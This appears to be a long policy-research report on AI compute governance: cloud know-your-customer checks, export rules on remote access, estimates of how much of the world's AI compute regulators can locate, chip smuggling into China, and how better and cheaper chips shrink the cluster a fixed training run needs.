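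A reseller buys computing in bulk and rents it out, so the provider's customer is the reseller, and the provider does not know the users. The provider can require the reseller to check their identities, but it then depends on records it did not collect. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that customers may share resources and that workloads may move between connected sites, which makes it harder to attribute computing to any one customer.

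In bare-metal rental, the customer takes whole machines and installs its own operating system. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud provider controls the host system and can trust the counters, but that assumption would not hold here. The provider would still have its billing records, power meters and the traffic through its network switches. It would therefore know much less about individual chips but only a little less about how much hardware the customer has.

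### Pressure from chip suppliers

The November rule makes suppliers question foreign data centres about their customers before selling them chips. Katten recommends that lenders make similar checks before financing a data centre, so poor customer records may make it harder to raise money as well as to buy chips.

Nvidia reportedly began pressing its customers before the rule appeared. In late 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had told data-centre operators to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, Nvidia introduced the condition over the summer and had more than halved the number of Asian companies authorised to buy its AI chips that year.

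The evidence for the 51% condition is thin. The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* says that Reuters could not immediately verify the story and that Nvidia reportedly gave no written notice. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* says that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the story and that the limit covers only future contracts. Accounts also differ on whether the 51% refers to services or revenue.

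Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* says that operators must now track the Chinese share of their business. If the report is right, they have a new reason to find out where their customers come from. But Nvidia's limit is a poor substitute for the government's. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to a single Chinese company and satisfy Nvidia, while exceeding the government's remote-access threshold more than six times over.

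### Objections on privacy, cost and trade

Heim and colleagues report that critics called the January 2024 proposal's coverage of all foreign customers ineffective against cyberattacks, intrusive and bad for American providers' competitiveness. They cite a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. Their own proposal covers only customers with enough computing power to develop or run frontier AI.

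That narrower scope answers much of the privacy objection, because nearly all the customers are companies and European data-protection law mainly protects individuals. Rahman and Tajdari also say that their counters reveal nothing directly about a model's parameters or training data. More detailed measurements carry more risk. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals of this general kind to recover the design and parameters of neural networks, and even users' text. Their own classifier worked almost as well at 1/256 of the original sampling rate, so an inspector could probably collect much less detail without losing much accuracy.

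Monitoring a workload by reading the built-in counters does not measurably slow it, whereas Rahman and Tajdari cite an older technique that made work 13 to 54 times slower. Identity checks take staff time, and the usual proposal is to limit them to large customers. That works under the November rule only if BIS applies its threshold to each restricted company separately, which is still unclear. Otherwise operators will also have to check who owns their small customers.

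The trade objection is that customers will move to cloud providers that ask fewer questions. TechRadar reports that a Singapore provider told the Financial Times that Nvidia's limit would "definitely hurt business" if strictly applied. Yeni Şafak quotes Nvidia as arguing that if the world's clouds run on foreign chips, "the model and application layers will be foreign-built as well".

The objection was stronger against the 2024 proposal, which bound only American providers and their resellers, so a customer could have gone to a foreign cloud that used the same chips. The November rule applies to any company that operates the chips abroad. To avoid the checks lawfully, a customer would have to use chips outside American control, which do not yet seem to be a close substitute. TechRadar reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sold in China in October 2026 for about $2.8 million, more than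 four times the international price. As Chinese chips improve, that premium should shrink and the risk of losing customers should grow.

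## Estimating the share of AI compute that regulators can observe

A cloud provider's records cover only the chips that provider runs, so judging the visibility assumption requires estimating how much of the world's AI compute an authority can see and how much it knows about that part. By a rough estimate from public data, researchers can locate about 45% of the world's AI compute. They can probably name the user of only half of that, and they rarely know what the chips are doing.

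### Four levels of observation

An authority can observe a group of chips at four levels:

1. **Site.** The authority knows where the chips are and roughly how much computing power the site holds.
2. **Owner.** It also knows who owns them.
3. **User.** It also knows which company is running work on them.
4. **Workload.** It also knows what that work is, at least well enough to recognise a large training run.

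A chip counts as observed at one level only if it also counts at every earlier level, so the observed share cannot rise from one level to the next. Cluster reporting depends on knowing the chip's site and owner, while a KYC rule depends on knowing its user. A threshold on training compute depends on knowing the workload, unless the regulator accepts the developer's own count.

The analyst first estimates the computing power of all AI chips in service and sorts it by country and owner. The analyst then estimates how much of the total is at known sites, and how much of that meets each further level of visibility. Smuggled and Chinese-made chips need separate treatment because the usual records omit them or list them in the wrong place.

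### Counting the world's chips

Chip designers seldom publish unit sales. The fullest public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware. Its *Methodology* for chip sales explains that the Nvidia estimates start from the company's reported quarterly revenue. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an estimated price. It estimates the number of Google's chips from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. For Huawei, the main Chinese designer, it relies on outside analysts.

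Nvidia's chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% above and 15% below his figures. Other chip designers disclose less data for checking the model's estimates. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, and its figures for Amazon's chips are the least certain.

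Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. A later Epoch AI report describes one quantity of chips as roughly 3% of the world stock at the end of 2025, which implies a stock of about 22 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the stock grew at the same rate, it reached 32 to 47 million by the start of November 2026. The calculation below uses 40 million.

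Epoch AI does not subtract chips that are no longer in use, but the correction would be small. The stock has grown 2.5-fold each year, so chips more than four years old make up only 2.6% of everything ever sold, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. Even if every chip failed after three years, the loss would be about 6%.

Chips that have been sold but not yet switched on reduce the total much more. Epoch AI generally assumes that chips are deployed one quarter after they are sold, and at this rate of growth the last quarter's sales are about a fifth of the total, or 8 million. Subtracting both groups from 40 million leaves about 31 million H100-equivalents in service.

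Epoch AI's analysis of customs records suggests that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everywhere else. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the 2025 survey of 500 machines, put China at 15%. The survey counted machines found in public sources, so its national shares depend on how much is published about each country's machines.

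### Finding the sites

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated that its survey covered 10% to 20% of world capacity as of March 2025. Coverage varied widely by owner. The survey located about 43% of Meta's H100s, under 5% of Google's, and none of Apple's or Tencent's. It also included less than 4% of the chips Google designs for itself. Companies that sell or rent out chips have a reason to advertise large installations, while Google had little to gain from describing machines that only it used.

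The survey also tried to match machines to the 25 largest known training runs. About half of the runs had a plausible match, but only a third had official confirmation that the machine had done the training.

Epoch AI's newer database is built up from individual data centers. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described a first edition covering 13 American sites and about 15% of world compute. *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and the estimate for November 6 is 45%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. Researchers have to keep updating the database to hold coverage steady. With world compute growing 2.5 times a year, coverage would fall from 45% to 18% in twelve months if the known sites stopped growing and researchers added no new ones.

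Researchers at Epoch AI usually begin their search for a data centre with a news report, a company announcement or a social media post. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres gives the example of Madison County, Mississippi, where the New York Times had reported Amazon facilities. The researchers scanned satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

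Cooling units on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Researchers also use the cooling to estimate the data centre's size, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They count the units, measure their fans, look up how much heat equipment of that size removes, and convert that figure into IT power, the electricity available to the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in the permit.

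Air-quality permits are a second source. American data centres normally need them for their diesel generators, and the applications often give the number of buildings, the address and the owner. To convert power to computing capacity, Epoch AI has to infer which chips are inside, usually from what the owner was buying at the time.

Epoch AI expects any one estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Larger errors occur when researchers misidentify the equipment. They first mistook the cooling at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for a different type and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

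These results qualify Sastry and colleagues' view that most data centres are easy to identify from satellite images. Images work well for confirming and measuring a site whose rough location is known, but they have been tested much less as a way to find sites that nobody has mentioned. The 45% comes overwhelmingly from companies that were not hiding their data centres.

Small sites are the main known gap in the census. Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. In Epoch AI's figures for computing power and IT power, four of the largest sites average about 1,080 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site could hold around 100,000 H100-equivalents, the reporting threshold proposed in the United States in 2024. A cluster of 32,000, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, would need only about 30 megawatts, so a small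 site could still carry out a training run the authority wants to know about.

### From sites to owners and users

Once researchers have found a site they can usually name its owner. In late November 2026 the database covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. The five with the most computing power hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents between them, roughly a seventh of the chips in service:

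| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 |
| Pryor (North) | Google | 637,000 |

Ownership is also easier to establish from sales data than location is. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator could therefore know who owns most of the world's AI compute without knowing which buildings it is in. Ownership of the rest is less clear, because Epoch AI groups many smaller buyers under "Other" and, according to its *Methodology* for chip ownership, has no full breakdown of that category.

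It is harder to identify who uses AI chips than who owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company. Google divides its chips among its own AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers, in proportions it does not publish. In September 2026, Epoch AI began to estimate how much compute five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). These totals help in judging which developers have enough compute for a frontier training run, but a regulator cannot use them to identify who is using a particular cluster. Developers and cloud companies often agree by contract to keep that secret.

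### Smuggled chips

A chip smuggled into China is already in the world total, because Nvidia recorded the sale, but the records still place it with its first buyer, perhaps in Malaysia. An analyst should therefore move smuggled chips from the first buyer's country to China without adding them to the total again.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock of AI compute and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

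Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. One method adds up known cases of chips being diverted from the legal supply chain and scales the total up to account for undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers on the black market inside China by the amount each one sells, which gives a median of 700,000.

The known cases come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly 90% of that.

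| Case | H100-equivalents | How it came to light | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 | Export officials stopped shipments to a buyer; prosecutors charged employees in March 2026 | Criminal charges, not yet proven |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Bloomberg compared the firm's imports with a count of chips at its sites | Press allegation; the chips' location is unknown |
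| Aperia | 10,000 | Public allegation of diversion | Allegation |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | American prosecution | Plea deal |

American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Super Micro sent $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to an intermediary that was passing it on to China. They specifically trace $510 million worth of servers to China in April and May 2025, but allege that most of the intermediary's orders went there. BIS had stopped Super Micro's shipments to the intermediary long before the public learned of the case.

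Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly that the other 50,000 or so went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

Journalists found most of the evidence on resale by talking to sellers, reading contracts and looking at photographs of the hardware. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11 of them. The Financial Times reported sales of more than $1 billion between April and July 2025, when the United States had also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Some of the chips sold may also appear in the Super Micro case.

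The detection rate is the largest unknown. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists find between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a median of 25%, although a note in the same report gives 60% as the upper end. If 80% of the allegations are accurate, 226,000 of the alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents reached China. The total diverted would then be about 900,000 if a quarter were detected, or 2.3 million if a tenth were. Epoch AI's own median estimate of the total is lower because it also discounts individual cases, including Megaspeed.

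The assumed 25% rate comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The comparison seems reasonable, since investigators who catch a repeat offender can go back through old invoices, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

Two other estimates are lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, built on that work and estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Because the estimates share data and methods, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

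Diversion of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be a small share of Nvidia's sales, at 3%, but enough to supply 20 clusters of 32,000 each. A regulator who relied on sales records would have the wrong location for all of them. Nvidia has maintained that diversion is negligible.

### Chinese-made chips

American export records do not include chips that China makes and uses at home, and there is little evidence on how many it makes. Epoch AI's figures for legal imports and domestic production together come to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but they do not separate out domestic production. Adding the smuggling estimates brings China's total to 1.5 to 2.8 million.

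Counts of machines inside China are incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that its own list covered between 10% and 20% of Chinese capacity each year from 2020 to 2024, as estimated by the market-research firm IDC. Chinese announcements often leave out the type and number of chips, or give one figure for several sites. After American sanctions on its supercomputing centres, China also stopped submitting machines to the international Top500 list in 2022. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the public data on Chinese systems as a lower bound.

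Satellites can still find large Chinese sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own chips, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. That is about 78,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the 32,000 in the earlier calculation.

A second approach is to compare demand for compute with supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips China could have obtained through every route, and a companion article estimates how much compute the country's developers need to train and run their models. Demand well above supply would suggest that the count missed some chips or that Chinese developers rent compute abroad.

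### A worked example for an American regulator

An American regulator with only public evidence could use the table to estimate what share of the world's AI compute it can observe. Each input is the fraction of compute from the previous level that also passes the current one. Multiplying the inputs down the column gives the share of world compute observed. Each cell lists low, central and high values.

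| Level | Input | Basis for the input | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 30% / 45% / 78% | Epoch AI, November 2026 | 30% / 45% / 78% |
| Owner | 90% / 97% / 100% | Assumed; the database names an owner for the leading sites | 27% / 44% / 78% |
| User | 25% / 50% / 70% | Assumed, using the five largest sites as a guide | 7% / 22% / 55% |
| Workload | 0% / 10% / 33% | Low and central assumed; high from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 0% / 2% / 18% |

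Colossus 2, Abilene and New Carlisle are each publicly tied to one main developer, and together they hold 68% of the compute at the five largest sites. The central value for the user input is lower than 68% because smaller sites attract less reporting. The high value for workloads is one third, the share of large training runs that the 2025 survey could confirm for a particular machine. This is generous, since those confirmations generally came after the training had finished.

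The low and high results assume all inputs take their worst or best values at once, so they are outer bounds, not confidence intervals. Subtracting retired chips from the total would raise the central site figure from 45% to about 46%, too little to matter here.

Changing one input at a time, with the others held at their central values, shows which matters most. Raising site coverage from 30% to 78% raises the user-level share from 15% to 38%. Raising the fraction of users known from 25% to 70% raises it from 11% to 31%, while the owner input shifts it by only about two points. Better site coverage would therefore narrow the estimate the most for the first three levels. For workloads, the workload input has the largest effect, moving the final share between 0% and 7%, compared with about 1% to 4% for site coverage.

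Smuggling has a small effect on the estimate for the world and a large effect on the estimate for China. If none of the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is at a known site, they account for about 2 percentage points of the 55% of world compute that researchers could not locate. Most of the unlocated compute probably belongs to lawful owners who have never had to report where it is.

Even so, 55% of 31 million is about 17 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 500 clusters of 32,000. Most of those chips are probably too scattered or too busy serving customers to train a frontier model. But with this many chips, a high percentage does not prove that a regulator would notice a large training run. The regulator also needs to know the size of the biggest site it could have missed.

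### What a government could add

Public researchers have to infer facts that a government with the power to demand records could get directly from companies. Requests to the five largest owners would cover 71% of the world's AI compute, including the compute in their data centres abroad.

The next table repeats the calculation for a regulator that can compel companies to produce such records. No American rule in force requires owners to report their clusters, so this is an estimate of what a government could learn, which is considerably more than it routinely collects now.

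| Level | Input | Basis for the input | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and owner | 71% / 80% / 90% | Low: the five largest owners. High: everything outside China. Central assumed | 71% / 80% / 90% |
| User | 70% / 85% / 95% | Assumed; providers know their direct customers but not every reseller's | 50% / 68% / 86% |
| Workload | 10% / 30% / 60% | Assumed; depends on developers' records and untested monitoring | 5% / 20% / 51% |

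Compelled records would nearly double the central share at the site level and raise it from 22% to 68% at the user level. They are most useful for identifying users, because satellite images cannot show who is renting the compute. The 90% estimate is optimistic because it assumes that foreign owners and governments cooperate. It would fall to about 88% if the customs-based figure for China omits smuggled chips.

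Published customs totals are too coarse for this estimate. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) found that the United States reported importing only $40 billion of chips in 2023, about 3% of world imports. These imports and domestic production together accounted for only half of the chips the country used. One likely reason is that many chips arrive inside finished servers and other products, which customs officers record under different headings. Officials would have to work from shipping documents and serial numbers instead.

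Import records are much more useful when compared with a count of the chips on site. Bloomberg made that comparison for Megaspeed, and a government with customs files and subpoena power could make it for every large buyer. Malaysia's planned disclosure duty would allow a rougher comparison. Confirming the location of individual chips is a separate problem.

Officials may also know things long before the public does, as the stopped shipments in the Super Micro case show. But one agency does not automatically have the data another has collected. Federal Reserve staff used Epoch AI's public data to analyse AI clusters. Private buyers can sometimes see more than officials or the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a data-centre model that it does not publish.

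These powers apply only within American jurisdiction. An American regulator can use a subpoena to make Microsoft name its tenants in Atlanta, but for Chinese sites, such as Huawei's in Horinger, it would still depend on satellites, intelligence and whatever the owners chose to announce.

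## Measuring how far better chips shrink the cluster a training run needs

An analyst can measure how fast better chips shrink the site that a regulator must be able to find by holding one training run fixed and recalculating what it needs whenever a new chip comes out. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Finishing a run of that size in 90 days at 40% utilisation requires a peak speed of about 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Dividing this by the rated speed of one chip gives the number of chips, and multiplying that number by the power and price of each chip gives the megawatts and dollars. This method leaves out savings from better algorithms, which must be measured separately.

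### Where the gains come from

Most of the gain comes from faster chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025. Among the fastest chips of each year, 16-bit speed grew by about 69% a year, launch price by 23% and power draw by 9%. Speed per watt therefore rose by 55% a year and speed per dollar by about 37%.

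Counting chips slightly overstates the change. Since its Blackwell generation of 2024, Nvidia has joined two large pieces of silicon in one package and sold them as a single chip, so some of the extra speed comes from more hardware in each one. Power is a steadier measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that leading machines' computing power per watt, counting the electricity used for cooling, grew by 34% a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the electricity needed for a fixed amount of computing halves about every 2.4 years.

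Chips also run faster with lower-precision numbers. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubles the H100's speed and more than quadruples the speed of a chip from Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin. Nvidia lists a Rubin chip at 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers and 35 × 10^15 with 4-bit numbers for training. Shorter numbers bring larger rounding errors, so developers usually keep some steps of training at higher precision.

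Memory and networking affect utilisation. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the speed at which the top chips read memory grew by only 30% a year, much more slowly than their arithmetic speed. Recent designs have partly made up for this. A Rubin chip reads memory 5.7 times as fast as an H100 and does 16-bit arithmetic four times as fast, although its 8-bit arithmetic is nearly nine times as fast. Nvidia also now links 72 chips directly in one rack, compared with eight in a standard H100 server. If this raised utilisation from 40% to 50%, a run would need a fifth fewer chips.

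### How fast the price is falling

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. An edition cited in May 2026 gave 37%. The difference may not mean much, since 37% falls within the new figure's 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

Epoch AI calculates this figure by dividing the combined TPP of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. An analyst looking at the series in the summer of 2024 might have concluded that progress had stopped, so it makes sense to judge the trend over at least one full chip generation.

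The 49% growth rate is probably too high for 16-bit training. The GB300, a later Blackwell chip, accounted for more than half of spending at the end of 2025. It has the same 16-bit speed as the earlier GB200 but is 1.5 times as fast at 4 bits, and Epoch AI's figures use the 4-bit speed. Using the GB300's 16-bit speed instead lowers the growth rate to about 40% a year, with no improvement between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues similarly criticize "Huang's law", an industry measure of chip progress that mixes number formats and gives nearly double their own rate.

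Epoch AI also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers. At those prices, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but an outside developer could not have bought it for that amount. A reasonable planning assumption for 16-bit training is that performance per dollar rises 37% to 40% a year, which halves the hardware cost of a training run of fixed size about every two years.

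### One training run on four generations of chips

The next table applies the method to the GPT-4-sized run. To estimate power use, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* multiplies a chip's rated draw by 2.03 to cover the rest of the server and the network, then by 1.10 for cooling and electrical losses. An H100 rated at 700 watts therefore needs about 1.56 kilowatts. This is more than the 1.25 kilowatts used earlier for the legal thresholds, a figure that left out networking and cooling.

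To estimate cost, the survey multiplies the chip's price by 1.64 for the server and 1.23 for the network, then subtracts a 15% bulk discount. Epoch AI's data imply 2025 prices of about $12,600 for an A100, $26,000 for an H100 and $37,000 for a GB200.

| Chip generation | Chips for 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | Power | Hardware cost | Chips for 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 20,600 | 18 MW | $445 million | 320,000 |
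| H100 (2022) | 6,400 | 10 MW | $285 million | 100,000 |
| GB200 and B200 (2024) | 2,600–2,900 | 5.5–7 MW | $125–165 million | 40,000–44,000 |
| Rubin (2026) | 1,600 | 4–6 MW | $150–215 million | 25,000 |

The range in the Blackwell row covers the GB200, which comes in racks of 72 and runs at 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and the B200 in eight-chip servers, which runs at 2.25 × 10^15. The multiplier for servers comes from an H100 system and may not fit newer racks. The lower power figure is based on a GB300 rack drawing about 140 kilowatts, according to Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, an investor's analysis of purchase orders. The lower cost is based on a price of at least $2.8 million for a GB200 rack, which Wing cites from Tom's Hardware.

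Estimates of the Rubin cluster's power use vary by source. Nvidia's figure is 40,000 chips in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn, which builds the racks, puts the figure at 3,557 racks per gigawatt, or 3.9 kilowatts per chip.

With H100s, the run needs almost exactly 10 megawatts, the level at which American guidance advises sellers to look more closely at a data centre. With Blackwell chips it needs less than that, and with Rubin it needs about half the power it needs with H100s. In 90 days, a 10-megawatt site could do about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP with A100s, 2 × 10^25 with H100s, and 3.2 to 5 × 10^25 with Rubin, roughly the amount Meta used for Llama 3.1.

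These figures all assume 16-bit arithmetic. If a developer could do the whole run at 8 bits without losing utilisation, 370 Rubin chips would be enough. They would fill about five racks and draw around a megawatt, too little to notice from outside. This is a best case, because memory would probably slow the chips down. Nvidia projects that Rubin will train a very large model with a quarter of the chips that a GB200 system needs. Rubin's 16-bit speed alone would reduce the number to five eighths, so the rest of the projected reduction must come from lower precision, memory and networking. No independent test has yet confirmed the projection.

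### What happens to a fixed capacity threshold

Reaching the reporting threshold the United States proposed in 2024, 10^20 FLOP/s, would take 320,000 A100s but only 25,000 Rubin chips. By the cost method above, the cost of hardware for such a cluster has fallen from about $7 billion with A100s to $4.5 billion with H100s and $2 billion to $2.6 billion with the GB200. As more companies can afford one, BIS's estimate that no more than 15 companies would have to report becomes less plausible each year.

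The threshold would still mean the same thing for training, since a cluster of that speed needs 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP whichever chips it contains. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that cheaper hardware does not change the risk from a model at a given compute threshold. It only lets more developers reach the threshold, and they think regulators should consider this when they adjust it.

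To keep the number of reporting companies steady, a regulator would have to raise the threshold by perhaps 40% a year. But the GPT-4-sized run needs only about 6% of the original threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, so the cluster's owner would not have to report even without an increase. Lowering the threshold enough to include that cluster would require many more owners to report, and officials would have to check their reports against ever smaller buildings. As hardware gets cheaper, the authority therefore receives more reports from companies that comply, while companies that don't comply become harder to find.

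The choice of number format affects such a rule much more for Rubin than it did for the H100. The threshold would be 25,000 Rubin chips at 16 bits, 5,700 at 8 bits or 2,900 at 4 bits. Using TPP no longer avoids the problem, since a Rubin chip scores 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 or 4 bits. The 12 million TPP limit on remote access equals about 190 chips at the lower score but only 85, slightly more than one rack, at the higher score.

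The compute used to train frontier models, which Epoch AI now estimates is growing fivefold a year, has grown faster than chips have improved. Sastry and colleagues write that compute governance works better when computing is expensive and large amounts of it require a large data centre. Both conditions still hold for frontier runs, but they hold less and less for a run the size of GPT-4's.

### Shortages and higher prices

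Memory prices rose sharply in 2026, and Rubin may have ended the fall in the cost of 16-bit training, at least for now. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that a Rubin rack costs large cloud companies $7.8 million, against about $4 million for a GB300 rack. Memory makes up a quarter of the Rubin rack's price. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* adds that the 72 main chips in a rack now cost almost $4 million, up 57% from about $2.5 million. Their 16-bit speed rose by 60%, so a dollar spent on the chips alone buys about as much 16-bit computing as before, but a dollar spent on the whole rack buys about 18% less.

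That last figure is uncertain because estimates of rack prices vary widely. Wing puts a GB300 rack at about $5 million and cites a Tom's Hardware estimate of $6 million to $6.5 million. At the higher estimate, a dollar spent on Rubin racks buys 23% to 33% more 16-bit computing than a dollar spent on GB300 racks. The setback also doesn't apply to low-precision work, since Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB300 at 8 bits for less than twice the price, by Morgan Stanley's estimates. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports early tests in which Rubin racks delivered five times the performance per dollar of GB200 racks, but those tests ran a finished model, which depends more on memory speed and low-precision arithmetic than training does.

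Prices may rise further. *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia has told large customers to expect increases of more than 15% on servers shipping in early 2027, again because of memory.

Rental prices also rose. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists typical H100 contract prices of $1.45 to $1.95 an hour in October 2025 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. The fixed run takes 13.9 million H100-hours, so its cost at those rates rose from $20–27 million to $29–38 million. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the increase to demand for Anthropic's models and open models, and to newly funded companies looking for chips.

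A regulator watching only the headline index could have missed this, because the index barely moved between October 2025 ($2.84) and March 2026 ($2.80). But H100s available without a contract had been sold out since February. Regulators have to track availability as well as price, since a developer cannot start a run if there are no chips to rent.

Higher prices do not make the cluster bigger, however. Digital Citizen reports recent rates of $5.50 to $5.80 an hour for a B200 and $2 to $3 for an H100. The fixed run would cost $34–36 million on 2,900 B200s, within the range of $28–42 million for 6,400 H100s. A developer who switched to the newer chips would save little or nothing, but the site would have fewer than half as many chips and draw about a third less power. A shortage can therefore limit who can train a model, but it usually does not make the training easier to see. The main exception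 is a developer who cannot get new chips and has to use more old ones.

### Published series to watch

The number of chips a training run needs would fall more slowly or stop falling if new chips were no faster than old ones, and the manufacturers' specifications would show this first. Epoch AI's databases of AI hardware and chip sales, both updated in November 2026, collect those specifications with estimates of price, power and sales. Four series are useful for tracking money, though none is enough by itself.

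| Series | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar | Average TPP per dollar across all chips sold | Data end in December 2025, before most of the 2026 price rises; credits 4-bit speed |
| Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) | Speed per inflation-adjusted dollar at 32 bits | Yearly updates; misses gains from lower precision |
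| SemiAnalysis, rental indexes | Hourly prices for the A100, H100 and B200, with H100 contract prices | Index can stay flat while chips are sold out |
| Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* | Median posted prices for 17 chip models at 75 providers | Mix of chips and providers changes from month to month |

Sarı's median for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, but Blackwell chips were only beginning to ship in October 2024, so the two medians describe largely different hardware. The median for the group containing the A100 and H100, which were on sale throughout, rose only from $1.35 to $1.60.

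Epoch AI's figure of 49% does not yet cover 2026. If the next edition shows growth near zero, an analyst should recalculate the growth rate at 16 bits and compare it with contract rental prices before deciding the trend has broken. Even then, only the dollar column of the cluster table would stop falling, unless chip speed and efficiency had also stalled.

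## Measuring algorithmic progress and the spread of older capabilities

Developers need fewer chips each year to perform a fixed number of operations, and fewer operations to reach a fixed level of ability. Algorithmic efficiency describes how much training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves when engineers find better model designs, training methods or data. If it improves threefold in a year, a developer can use 3 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP the year before.

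Researchers distinguish frontier progress from catch-up progress. Frontier progress is how much further the leading developers get with the compute they have. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Catch-up progress determines how soon smaller clusters can produce trailing capability, meaning what frontier models could do one or more years ago.

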